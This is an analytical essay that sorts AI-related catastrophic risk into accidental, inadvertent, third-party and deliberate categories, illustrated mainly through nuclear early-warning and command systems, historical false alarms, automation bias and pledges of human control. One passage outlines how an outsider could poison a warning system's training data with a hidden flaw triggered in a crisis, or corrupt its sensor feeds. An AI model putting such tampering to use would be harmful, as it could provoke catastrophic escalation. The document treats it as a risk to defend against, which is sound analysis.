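# Accidental, inadvertent, third-party and deliberate: four categories of AI-related catastrophic risk

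## What the four categories mean and how a case is sorted

Artificial intelligence could contribute to mass death in many ways. Writers on nuclear and biological danger often sort these by whether anyone intended the harm and, if so, who. The answer puts a case into one of four categories.

An accidental catastrophe begins with an event that nobody responsible for the system intended, such as a malfunction, a false reading or a laboratory leak. In an inadvertent catastrophe, someone acts intentionally but does not intend the catastrophic result, usually because they could not see that the act crossed a line. In third-party exploitation, an outsider intentionally causes the harm by manipulating or taking over someone else's system, or by turning two rivals against each other. In deliberate use, a person or government in control of the means chooses the harmful act and intends its result.

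Catastrophic AI risks can be sorted by criteria other than intention. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys several, including a split between disasters that strike decisively and those that accumulate. Sorting by intention is useful in practice because deliberate and accidental disasters need different remedies. For example, a threat of retaliation might deter a leader who wants a war, but it does nothing about a broken sensor, which has to be fixed or replaced.

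### Catastrophe, escalation and nuclear command

There is no agreed figure for how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic. In a recent MIT study, experts rated 24 risks from AI. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the study defined a catastrophe as any event that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had intangible effects on the scale of a civilisation. A single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage while killing a few thousand people or fewer. The study's main result, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths. The four categories concern deaths on a very large scale, the first criterion in the study's definition.

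Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk and covers only human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. A pandemic that killed five million people would be catastrophic but far from existential. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, urged AI companies, officials and journalists to distinguish between the two terms.

Most of the vocabulary of the four categories comes from the study of war, especially of escalation. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and three colleagues, is a standard treatment. The US Air Force commissioned it after a 2004 war game escalated out of control, surprising both players and controllers. *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant.

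The second half of that definition matters most, because more violence is not automatically escalation. The RAND study compares two American campaigns against Japan in the Second World War. Submarine attacks on Japanese merchant ships grew from almost nothing until they had wrecked the country's economy, but no single step changed the terms of the war. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima caused less death and damage than the first great fire raid on Tokyo five months earlier, but leaders on both sides understood Hiroshima as the start of a new phase.

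Thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may hold different ones. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, alliance planners chose cruise missiles for an attack on one air-defence target only because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation. Intelligence about the enemy would not always prevent such surprises. RAND points out that leaders often have no settled view about a step until somebody takes it, and that American leaders could not say for certain how they would respond to the destruction of US satellites.

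The most important threshold here is the nuclear one. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines nuclear escalation as the growth of a conventional conflict past a point that one or more parties regard as critical, ending in the use of nuclear weapons. That point differs from state to state. China says it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States keep the option of using nuclear weapons first against a broad range of threats, including non-nuclear ones. Geography also matters. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so radioactive fallout gives each a reason to hold back, but missiles also cross the short distance quickly and leave less time to judge whether an attack is real.

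A state makes that judgement through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures it uses to detect an attack and then order or withhold nuclear use. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, distinguishes positive from negative control within NC3. Positive control means the features and procedures that allow the forces to fire when the proper authority gives the order, and negative control means the features that stop them from firing at any other time. The two conflict because a system that can still fire after an enemy has destroyed half the chain of command almost necessarily has more ways to fire by mistake.

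According to SIPRI, AI can affect nuclear risk in three ways. It can become part of NC3, for instance in early warning. It can steer the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, as in Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously. It can also be used in military systems with no nuclear role, which still matter because nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, bombers or missile launchers. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements cover the final decision but not the software that shapes what the decision-maker sees beforehand.

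### Where the categories come from

Studies of escalation usually name three kinds: deliberate, inadvertent and accidental. RAND calls them mechanisms and illustrates each from history.

In deliberate escalation, leaders cross a threshold more or less knowingly because they expect, or at least hope, to end up better off. Germany's turn to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a standard example. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side intentionally does something that it does not regard as escalation but the other side does. For example, United Nations forces pushed north through Korea in late 1950. China had tried to signal that it would enter the war if they kept going, but too subtly. Washington did not grasp the danger, and Beijing did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Historians long assumed that China's threshold was the approach to the Yalu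 River on its border, but later research in Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, much further south. Historians may have misplaced this threshold despite having decades to study it, so commanders in the middle of a war have little reason to be confident that they know where a threshold lies.

Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody ordered. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the long bombing campaign against British cities. RAND also classes actions as accidental when troops misunderstand or ignore their leaders' wishes. SIPRI, writing seventeen years later, lists the same three kinds of escalation and also classes unauthorised action as accidental.

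The accidental, inadvertent and deliberate categories have no obvious place for an outsider who wants two other powers to fight. Cold War strategists called the war such an outsider might start a catalytic war, though many considered the idea unworkable. Writers on AI have taken it up again. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green discuss accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation together as forms of unintentional escalation. Their example is a limited conventional war in which a third party hacks one side's autonomous weapon and uses it to hit targets that both sides had so far avoided.

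James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, has done the most to develop the idea. Johnson's 2021 article *Catalytic nuclear war in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that it is becoming easier for a non-state group to provoke a nuclear war between others than to acquire or build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's review of Johnson's later book, *AI and the Bomb*, described the catalytic scenario as one in which non-state actors, or states without nuclear weapons, use AI to cause a nuclear war among the states that have them. Johnson's 2023 essay lists accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation as the three unintentional paths to nuclear war, the same grouping that Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green use.

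A catalytic war is "unintentional" only from the point of view of the two states that end up fighting, since neither wanted to, while the outsider who plots the war intends it. Johnson's 2021 abstract combines both points of view by describing a third party's deliberate action that sets off an accidental nuclear confrontation. Whether the war was intended therefore depends on whose intentions are meant.

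The four-part list deals with this by giving outsiders their own category. Three of its names come from escalation studies. The fourth, third-party, broadens the idea of catalytic war to include anyone who hijacks another's system to cause mass harm, whether or not two rivals go to war as a result. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green come close to the same list, as does Johnson, because a heading for unintentional escalation implies an intentional kind. The broader definition matters mainly outside the nuclear field, because it covers a hacked laboratory as well as a hacked radar.

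### The same words in other hands

Authors use these terms differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses "deliberate" for any adversary's action and "inadvertent" for a failure by the people or machines on one's own side. RAND would call most of those failures accidental.

The same confusion between "inadvertent" and "accidental" appears in a description of a famous false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) credits Petrov with saving the world from "inadvertent nuclear escalation". By RAND's definitions, however, the near miss was accidental, because it began when a satellite misidentified sunlight as missiles, which nobody had intended.

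The word "catalytic" is even more confusing. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) defines a catalytic nuclear war as one that a state starts because non-nuclear weapons threaten its existence or that of an ally it has firmly promised to defend. This definition doesn't require an outsider to be involved. The book divides nuclear war into seven classes: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. The last three would all fit under "accidental" in a looser scheme, but the book reserves that word for mishaps. It calls a war unauthorised if a subordinate fires without orders, and misinformed if leaders act on false information.

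The Future of Life Institute's *AI and Nuclear Problem Analysis and Policy Recommendations* uses a newer term, "artificial escalation", for a spiral between rival powers' AI systems, and classifies it as inadvertent escalation. This classification is reasonable, though it assumes that somebody intended each step the software took.

These differences in usage aren't errors, but they mean that a claim such as "AI mainly raises the risk of inadvertent escalation" can be true under one set of definitions and false under another. It is safer to ignore the label and look at what happened.

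### Three questions

Three questions are enough to sort most cases: whether anyone intended the act, whether they intended the catastrophic result, and whether the intention was the system owner's or an outsider's. "Owner" here means whoever is responsible for the system, such as the state that runs the radar or the institute that runs the laboratory.

| Category | Did anyone intend the act? | Did they intend the catastrophic result? | Whose intention was it? |
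|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | No | No | Nobody's |
| Inadvertent | Yes | No | The owner's |
| Third-party exploitation | Yes | Yes | An outsider's |
| Deliberate use | Yes | Yes | The owner's |

The first question is hard to answer because a catastrophe usually involves several acts. Suppose a false alarm leads a president to order a nuclear strike. The president intended the order. If the test were applied to that final act, nearly every nuclear war would count as deliberate, and only those started by missiles that launched themselves would count as accidental. The test therefore has to be applied to the event that started the chain. With a false alarm, that event is whatever made an attack seem real.

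Sorting a case by the start of its causal chain is a choice, and others have handled the problem differently. RAND describes its three mechanisms as "ideal types" that real events can mix, and gives almost exactly this case as an example. A state that escalates on purpose after a false report of an attack is doing something deliberate that in some ways resembles an accident. The National Academies avoid the mixture by making "misinformed" war a separate class. Sorting by the start of the chain has an advantage over both approaches because it identifies what somebody could have fixed. Its drawback is that chains have no natural beginning, since one could always go back another step, to the officials who bought the software or the rivalry that made them want it.

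The second question separates inadvertent from deliberate harm, and here the four-part list differs slightly from RAND. RAND counts escalation as deliberate if the decision-makers recognised that their action would or could cross a threshold, even if they did not foresee where it would lead. In the four-part list, the question is about the catastrophe itself. Suppose a leader fires one small nuclear weapon at an enemy base, hoping to frighten the enemy into talks, and sets off an all-out exchange instead. For RAND, the first shot is deliberate. By the three questions, the destruction of the base and its surroundings is deliberate because the leader intended it, but the exchange that follows is something the leader risked and did not want. The two stages need separate answers, and a single label for the whole war would hide the fact that the leader misjudged the enemy.

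The third question arises only when somebody intended something. It usually has a clear answer, but an officer who fires without orders is not clearly an "owner" or an "outsider". This is one reason the National Academies separate unauthorised war from the rest.

Biological outbreaks are customarily divided into natural, accidental and deliberate. The first category covers events that nobody caused, and the nuclear scheme does not need an equivalent. The biological scheme has no separate category for an experiment that goes to plan but produces something worse than its designers foresaw, or for an outsider who acts through somebody else's laboratory.

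### One alarm, four causes

A state's warning centre might use machine-learning software to combine satellite and radar data, and during a tense month that software might report incoming missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive within minutes, and the Future of Life Institute doubts that anyone would have time to independently verify the conclusions of an AI system in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The warning could have any of four causes, and the officers on duty would see the same screen in each case.

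The warning could come from a software fault. Perhaps the engineers trained the software on too few examples of an unusual cloud formation, and it has classified reflected light as rocket exhaust. Nobody intended the error, so the case is accidental, and the remedy is better engineering and procedure. For accidents in general, RAND recommends reliable design, careful rules for the forces, and competent operators who are alert to the danger. In a warning centre, that would include a second sensor that works on a different physical principle, and officers who have practised questioning the software. They need practice because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit called automation bias.

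Engineers can also estimate how often faults occur, and governments can limit that rate. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, as a safety standard that would go beyond promises of human oversight. AI may help to meet such a standard. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a non-profit security organisation, lists greater confidence in warnings among AI's possible benefits and new pathways to nuclear escalation among its risks.

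The second possibility is that the rival's forces are firing conventional missiles in a drill, and the software classifies the launches as the start of an attack because of their number and direction. The sensors are working correctly and the missiles are real, so better sensors would not prevent the error. This case is inadvertent because the rival's commanders meant to fire the missiles but had no idea how the drill would look from across the border.

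Threats do not help either, because they work by changing a decision to escalate, and the commanders never made one. RAND says an adversary has to be "enlightened" before it can be deterred from such a step. In practice, the rival would give notice of exercises, and each side would tell the other which manoeuvres it finds alarming. Governments rarely volunteer the second kind of information, because telling a rival which drills frighten them most also reveals where they feel weakest.

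There is some reason to call this a fault, since the software misclassified the launches and better software might well have prevented the alarm. But a telephone call the day before would also have prevented it, with the software unchanged. No call could have prevented the fault in the first case, because the rival had done nothing that it could have announced.

Third, a hostile group, or a state that would benefit from a war between the other two, may have fed false missile tracks into the warning network. The Federation of American Scientists describes two ways to do this. The attacker can corrupt the software's training data, leaving a flaw that stays hidden until a crisis triggers it, or corrupt the sensor feeds while the system is running. In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson expects AI to bring manipulation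 of this general kind within reach of less sophisticated groups.

The remedy for planted data is security, which means protecting the training data and the sensor links and checking both for tampering. Failure rates from ordinary testing are a poor guide to this risk, because a system that fails once in ten million hours of testing can still fail on the day an attacker chooses. Threatening the rival would be harmful, because the rival has done nothing and the attacker wants such a threat. Deterring the attacker is also difficult, because someone first has to identify the attacker, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that third parties may be able to use the confusion of a crisis to stay anonymous. A trusted line between the two capitals would be very useful here, as it would during the exercise.

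The last possibility is that the alarm is a pretext. The leader has already decided to strike and wants a reason that the generals and the public will accept. An aide arranges the alarm, or a doubtful one turns up and the leader chooses to believe it. This is deliberate use, and in a sense nothing in the command system has failed. In Johnson's terms, positive control has worked as intended, because the proper authority gave an order and the forces obeyed. Negative control is only meant to stop people without that authority.

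Better sensors would help only by making it harder for such a leader to pass the strike off as a mistake. Deterrence might stop the leader, and according to RAND it can work by threatening a punishment that outweighs the gains, making the gains look unattainable, or making restraint more attractive. If the strike went ahead, the government would presumably call it a mistake. Foreigners would struggle to disprove this because, as the Federation of American Scientists observes, outsiders can seldom verify a state's claims about how its people and its AI systems share control.

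These remedies interfere with one another, so a government cannot apply them all at full strength and has to consider which case it is likely to face. RAND warns that steps to deter an enemy can make accidents more likely, and that steps to reassure an enemy can suggest a reluctance to fight and so invite a deliberate attack. For example, missiles that can launch within minutes of a warning may discourage a rival who is looking for an excuse to strike first, since a first strike might not catch them on the ground. But they also leave officers in the warning centre less time to discover a fault, telephone to ask about an exercise or notice that someone has tampered with the data.

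## Accidents in nuclear warning and command systems

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take much less. In that time, a warning has to pass from sensors to computers, then to officers, and then to a leader who can order a launch. Militaries can use AI at each step, and each step has its own typical mistake.

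### From the sensor to the leader

Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later, once they rise above the horizon. Computers then separate these signals from the background. This step has long been automated. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, mentions an American network that combined data from hundreds of radars as early as the late 1950s. Machine learning could sort the signals better, but it needs examples. No country has ever launched a mass nuclear attack, so engineers have to train the software on missile tests and simulations. If a signal resembles nothing in the training data, the software may still assign it to one of the classes it was trained on.

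At the next step, software merges the feeds into a single picture, and a language model might describe that picture in words. Such models sometimes produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so an officer who reads that four missiles are heading for the coast cannot tell from the wording whether the report is true. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, list these "hallucinations" among the main dangers, along with the difficulty of finding out how a model reached its answer.

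The officers then assess the warning. The best-known failure at this stage is automation bias, in which officers trust the system too much. Saltini and Pan also point to the opposite failure, in which officers distrust the system so much that they hesitate over a correct warning.

The leader comes last, hearing the assessment in a hurried conference and choosing among options that others have prepared. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that software will generate those options and leave out the more imaginative ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, where participants thought AI might be fairly safe in weapons research but could pose extreme risks in advising decision-makers.

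Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how much AI is already in these systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Five months later, participants at the February meeting assumed that AI was already in parts of them. The difference may only reflect which systems they counted as nuclear command systems. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many ordinary intelligence systems feed into them. A language model that helps an analyst draft a routine assessment may therefore influence a nuclear decision without the leader knowing. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear planning.

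### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the joint US-Canadian air defence command (NORAD) and at other American command posts showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected anything, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

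Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, the screens showed two missiles from submarines and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, screens in different command posts didn't match, and the sensors again showed nothing. Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check its communication lines. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the failing chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

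In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the launch of five American missiles. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident as an example of what happens when a state relies on an immature, partly automated system. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had reason to doubt the alarm because the system was new, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he expected an American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles rather than five. He later admitted that he had never been entirely sure the alarm was false.

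On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could see that it was flying away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

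The 1995 case is the hardest of the four to classify. It resembles inadvertent escalation because the scientists meant to launch the rocket but did not foresee how it would look to Russia. But they had given the warning that normally prevents such a misunderstanding, and it got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. Nobody intended that, so the alarm fits better among the accidents.

All four alarms ended because someone compared the warning with evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. AI software that merges every feed into one picture can prevent this comparison. In June 1980, the disagreement between the screens was a clue, and a program that reconciled the numbers before displaying them would have hidden it.

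### Why most alarms are false

Even an extremely accurate detector will give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values.

Suppose a warning system checks for an attack once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. It raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000 and detects 99.9% of real attacks. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1% a year, which is high for something that has not happened since the invention of ballistic missiles. The system will average 8,760 ÷ 100,000 = 0.088 false alarms a year, or about one every eleven years, and 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.01, true alarms a year. Only about 10% of its alarms will therefore be real (0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.088)), even though the system is right 99.999% of the time when there is no attack.

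The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative case | Expected false alarms | Expected true alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, one sensor | 0.088 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Ordinary year, one sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 0.0088 | 0.01 | 53% |
| Ordinary year, a second independent sensor must agree | 0.000088 | 0.01 | 99% |
| One tense week with a 1% chance of attack, one sensor | 0.0017 | 0.01 | 86% |

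In the third row, the second sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand. Adding this sensor helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first, but only if the two are independent. If both feeds pass through the same software, one fault can corrupt both, and the result moves back towards the first row. An outsider who planted false data in that software could also corrupt both feeds.

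In the last row, the sensor is no better than before, but its alarms are much more credible because an attack has become more likely. Officers who dismiss an alarm in a quiet year and take it seriously in a crisis are reasoning correctly. But an alarm in a crisis can still be false, and the estimate that an attack has become likely is itself a guess, which AI may have helped to form.

Real warning systems have been wrong far more often than the imaginary one. A 1980 report to the US Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 false alarms in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack might be under way, and four more that went beyond that stage. This is about a hundred a year, roughly a thousand times the rate in the example. Officers dismissed nearly all of them quickly, partly because they had so much practice. Operators of a far more accurate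 system might see an alarm only once in their careers, so they would have little experience of false ones.

### Can an organisation prevent such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties, however careful their operators are. The parts interact in ways the operators cannot foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one spreads before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

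Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached a more hopeful view by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work every day with very few disasters. In what became known as high-reliability theory, they attributed this record to backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and crews with the authority to stop an operation when something looks wrong.

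The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. One of his cases is from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a fault in the alarm system set off the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them before take-off by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

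The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also support Perrow, because they came from a training scenario and a line-checking message, both meant to make the system more dependable. But they support the Berkeley researchers too, because trained people used other sources of information to resolve the alarms. High-reliability theorists can also point out that no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the risk had been constant, eighty years without an accidental launch would rule out only an annual risk above about 4% at the usual 95% confidence level.

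AI increases both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Shanahan expects errors to spread between models in connected systems, and combinations of models to behave in ways nobody programmed. Faster processing also tightens the coupling. The measures that high-reliability theory recommends are still available, but they need operators who understand the system well enough to notice when it is wrong and who have time to act.

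Nuclear forces must reconcile positive control, which means that weapons always fire on a proper order, with negative control, which means that they never fire otherwise. Strategists call this the always/never dilemma. An aircraft carrier's flight deck can halt operations whenever there is doubt, but a nuclear force that did the same would fail at positive control, and an enemy could exploit the habit. McDonnell and colleagues therefore count a botched attempt to use nuclear weapons as a nuclear risk, alongside accidental and unauthorised escalation.

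Engineers face this dilemma when they set the detection threshold in warning software. A system that reports every faint signal will raise more false alarms, but one that reports only the clearest signals may miss a real attack. Su and colleagues find that fear of missing a stealthy or very fast strike may push states to adopt AI sooner and more widely. A government with that fear will presumably prefer the more sensitive setting and accept more false alarms.

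### How far people trust the machine

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, whose AI industries differ in size, to identify aircraft. Some participants received help, and the experimenters varied whether it came from a human analyst or an AI system and whether they described the source as highly competent. They also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

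People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to following it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and how the helper was described.

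The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results do not show how a trained officer would behave with missiles apparently on the way. They suggest that a short introductory course could be worse than no training if it moves operators from mild suspicion to the point where they trust the software most. Kimball similarly argues that stress leaves leaders in a crisis less able to question a confident answer.

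### Estimating the risk and setting a ceiling

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler, presents a mathematical model of nuclear war started by a false alarm. The paper calls such wars "inadvertent" because the leader who launches wrongly believes that the other side has attacked. In this report they would count as accidental because of the false alarm.

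The model combines two standard tools, a fault tree and a Poisson process. The fault tree lists the events that must all happen for a false alarm to start a war: the alarm occurs, no round of checking identifies it as false, and leaders decide to launch before they discover the mistake. The Poisson process treats false alarms as random events with a certain average rate. Multiplying that rate by the probability of failure at each stage gives the expected number of wars per year, λ, and the chance of at least one war in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). If λ were 0.01, the chance over fifty years would be 39%.

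Barrett, Baum and Hostetler based their model on public records of false alarms and rough estimates of how often the United States and Russia fall into crisis. Their estimates of the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war ranged from a small fraction of one percent to several percent. The range is so wide because there are no data on the most important input, the probability that a leader would launch on a false alarm. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk than for predicting a war.

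Saltini and Pan want governments to turn this kind of analysis into a rule that limits the probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example to below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. The idea comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators once mainly prescribed particular safety features, but in 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a numerical benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Operators could then choose how to meet it. Saltini and Pan argue that a similar limit would suit AI because each state will use the technology differently and any list of forbidden designs would soon be out of date.

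Saltini and Pan propose to calculate the risk with an event tree, which starts from one fault and follows what might happen next. A hypothetical example shows how demanding their ceiling of 1 in 10,000,000 a year is. Suppose software generates false threat data once in ten years. Backup systems fail to correct it one time in 1,000, officers fail to catch it one time in 100, and leaders launch on it one time in ten. The annual risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000,000, so this fault alone would reach the ceiling. If automation bias made the officers miss one error in ten instead of one in 100, the risk would be ten times the ceiling. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that this method handles human and organisational failings badly, and those failings matter most here.

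Even the lowest estimates from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler are far above the proposed ceiling, so existing command systems may already exceed it without any AI.

Verification would be harder still. Confirming such a low rate by observation, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years of operation without an accident. Inspectors would have to check the calculation instead, which means seeing the failure rates and layout of a rival's command system. No nuclear power is likely to allow that, because the same information would help an enemy disable the system. Saltini and Pan rightly say that promises of human control are also hard to verify, but a number that a government calculates in secret is no easier to check. The ceiling makes more sense as a standard that each state applies to itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise recommends self-imposed limits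 because international agreements on AI are difficult to verify. Saltini and Pan add that if the calculation proved impossible, or the lowest achievable risk proved too high, governments would at least have learned that human control was not enough.

### The case that AI could reduce accidents

The early literature on AI and nuclear weapons focused mostly on the dangers. McDonnell and colleagues describe a gradual shift towards the view that AI could be either stabilising or destabilising. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks.

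The most direct benefit of AI would be fewer mistakes. As the second row of the table shows, cutting a detector's false alarms by 90% would raise the share of alarms that are real from 10% to about half. Better software might well have recognised the clouds of 1983 or matched the Norwegian rocket of 1995 to the announcement of its launch. Shanahan, who is wary of AI in nuclear decisions, also expects it to be very useful in weapon safety and security, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* adds predictive maintenance, or replacing parts before they fail.

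The second benefit is that faster processing could detect an attack sooner and give leaders longer to respond, as Su and colleagues note. If software reduced the analysis from five minutes to one, a president would have four more minutes to telephone Moscow or wait for the radar. But a military that values speed may use those minutes to act sooner instead of giving them to the president. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy describes adoption as a race, and a participant at the February 2026 meeting warned that slow human channels have a calming effect that faster systems would remove.

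Making nuclear weapons harder to destroy can also gain time. Leaders feel pressure to launch on a warning because they fear losing their forces if they wait. A leader who is confident of being able to retaliate later can treat an alarm as a probable fault. McDonnell and colleagues list the survivability of nuclear forces among the areas where AI could lower the risk. AI that finds an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers would increase that pressure. Shanahan considers this one of the most destabilising uses of the technology, and thinks the risks of speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

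The benefits of AI seem most credible for tasks such as maintenance and planning, where people have time to find an error. In warning systems, AI would be most useful as an additional check on existing sensors, with its own data and the ability to cast doubt on an alarm. If it replaced the existing checks, the error rate would fall, but the system would lose the independent checks that ended all four historical alarms.

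### What the nuclear powers have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons by July 2026. It does not list Israel or North Korea. The seven states' promises differ a good deal in wording.

- **United States:** In May 2026 the Trump administration undertook to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This continues a policy from 2022. Congress has separately required "positive human actions" in carrying out such decisions.
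- **Britain and France:** Both signed a 2022 paper with the United States promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. Britain has also promised political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for such use.
- **China:** President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 added that humans must bear ultimate responsibility.
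- **Russia:** Its 2026 report to the conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty assigns human involvement and judgement a "decisive role". Russia opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it.
- **India and Pakistan:** India stated in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it.

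The word "informing" in the American, British and French texts matters because it extends their promise beyond the final decision to the warning centre, although none of the three governments has explained what it requires there. Shanahan points out that the 2022 paper does not mention AI. The United States also dropped a similar sentence about nuclear weapons from the final version of its 2023 declaration on military AI.

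These promises rule out a machine that launches or retaliates by itself. They would not have prevented any of the four false alarms, each of which had people in the loop throughout. They are also not binding. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have made no formal commitment to renounce them. The treaty conference ended in May without an agreed document. According to SIPRI (2026), neither China nor India has endorsed the declarations from the international summits on responsible military AI. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

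Kimball proposes that such talks begin with a formal commitment to human control, then move to technical "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Perry World House thinks agreement may be easier on AI in nuclear forces than on most other nuclear questions. Militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover systems that will still be in development for years.

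## Inadvertent escalation between nuclear powers

A nuclear war could begin even if every sensor works and every soldier obeys orders. One state deliberately makes a conventional military move that crosses a threshold its planners did not see, and its rival interprets the move as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The rival then fires nuclear weapons while it still can, or prepares to fire them in a way that frightens the first state into acting. Each decision may look sensible to the people who make it.

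### Posen's argument

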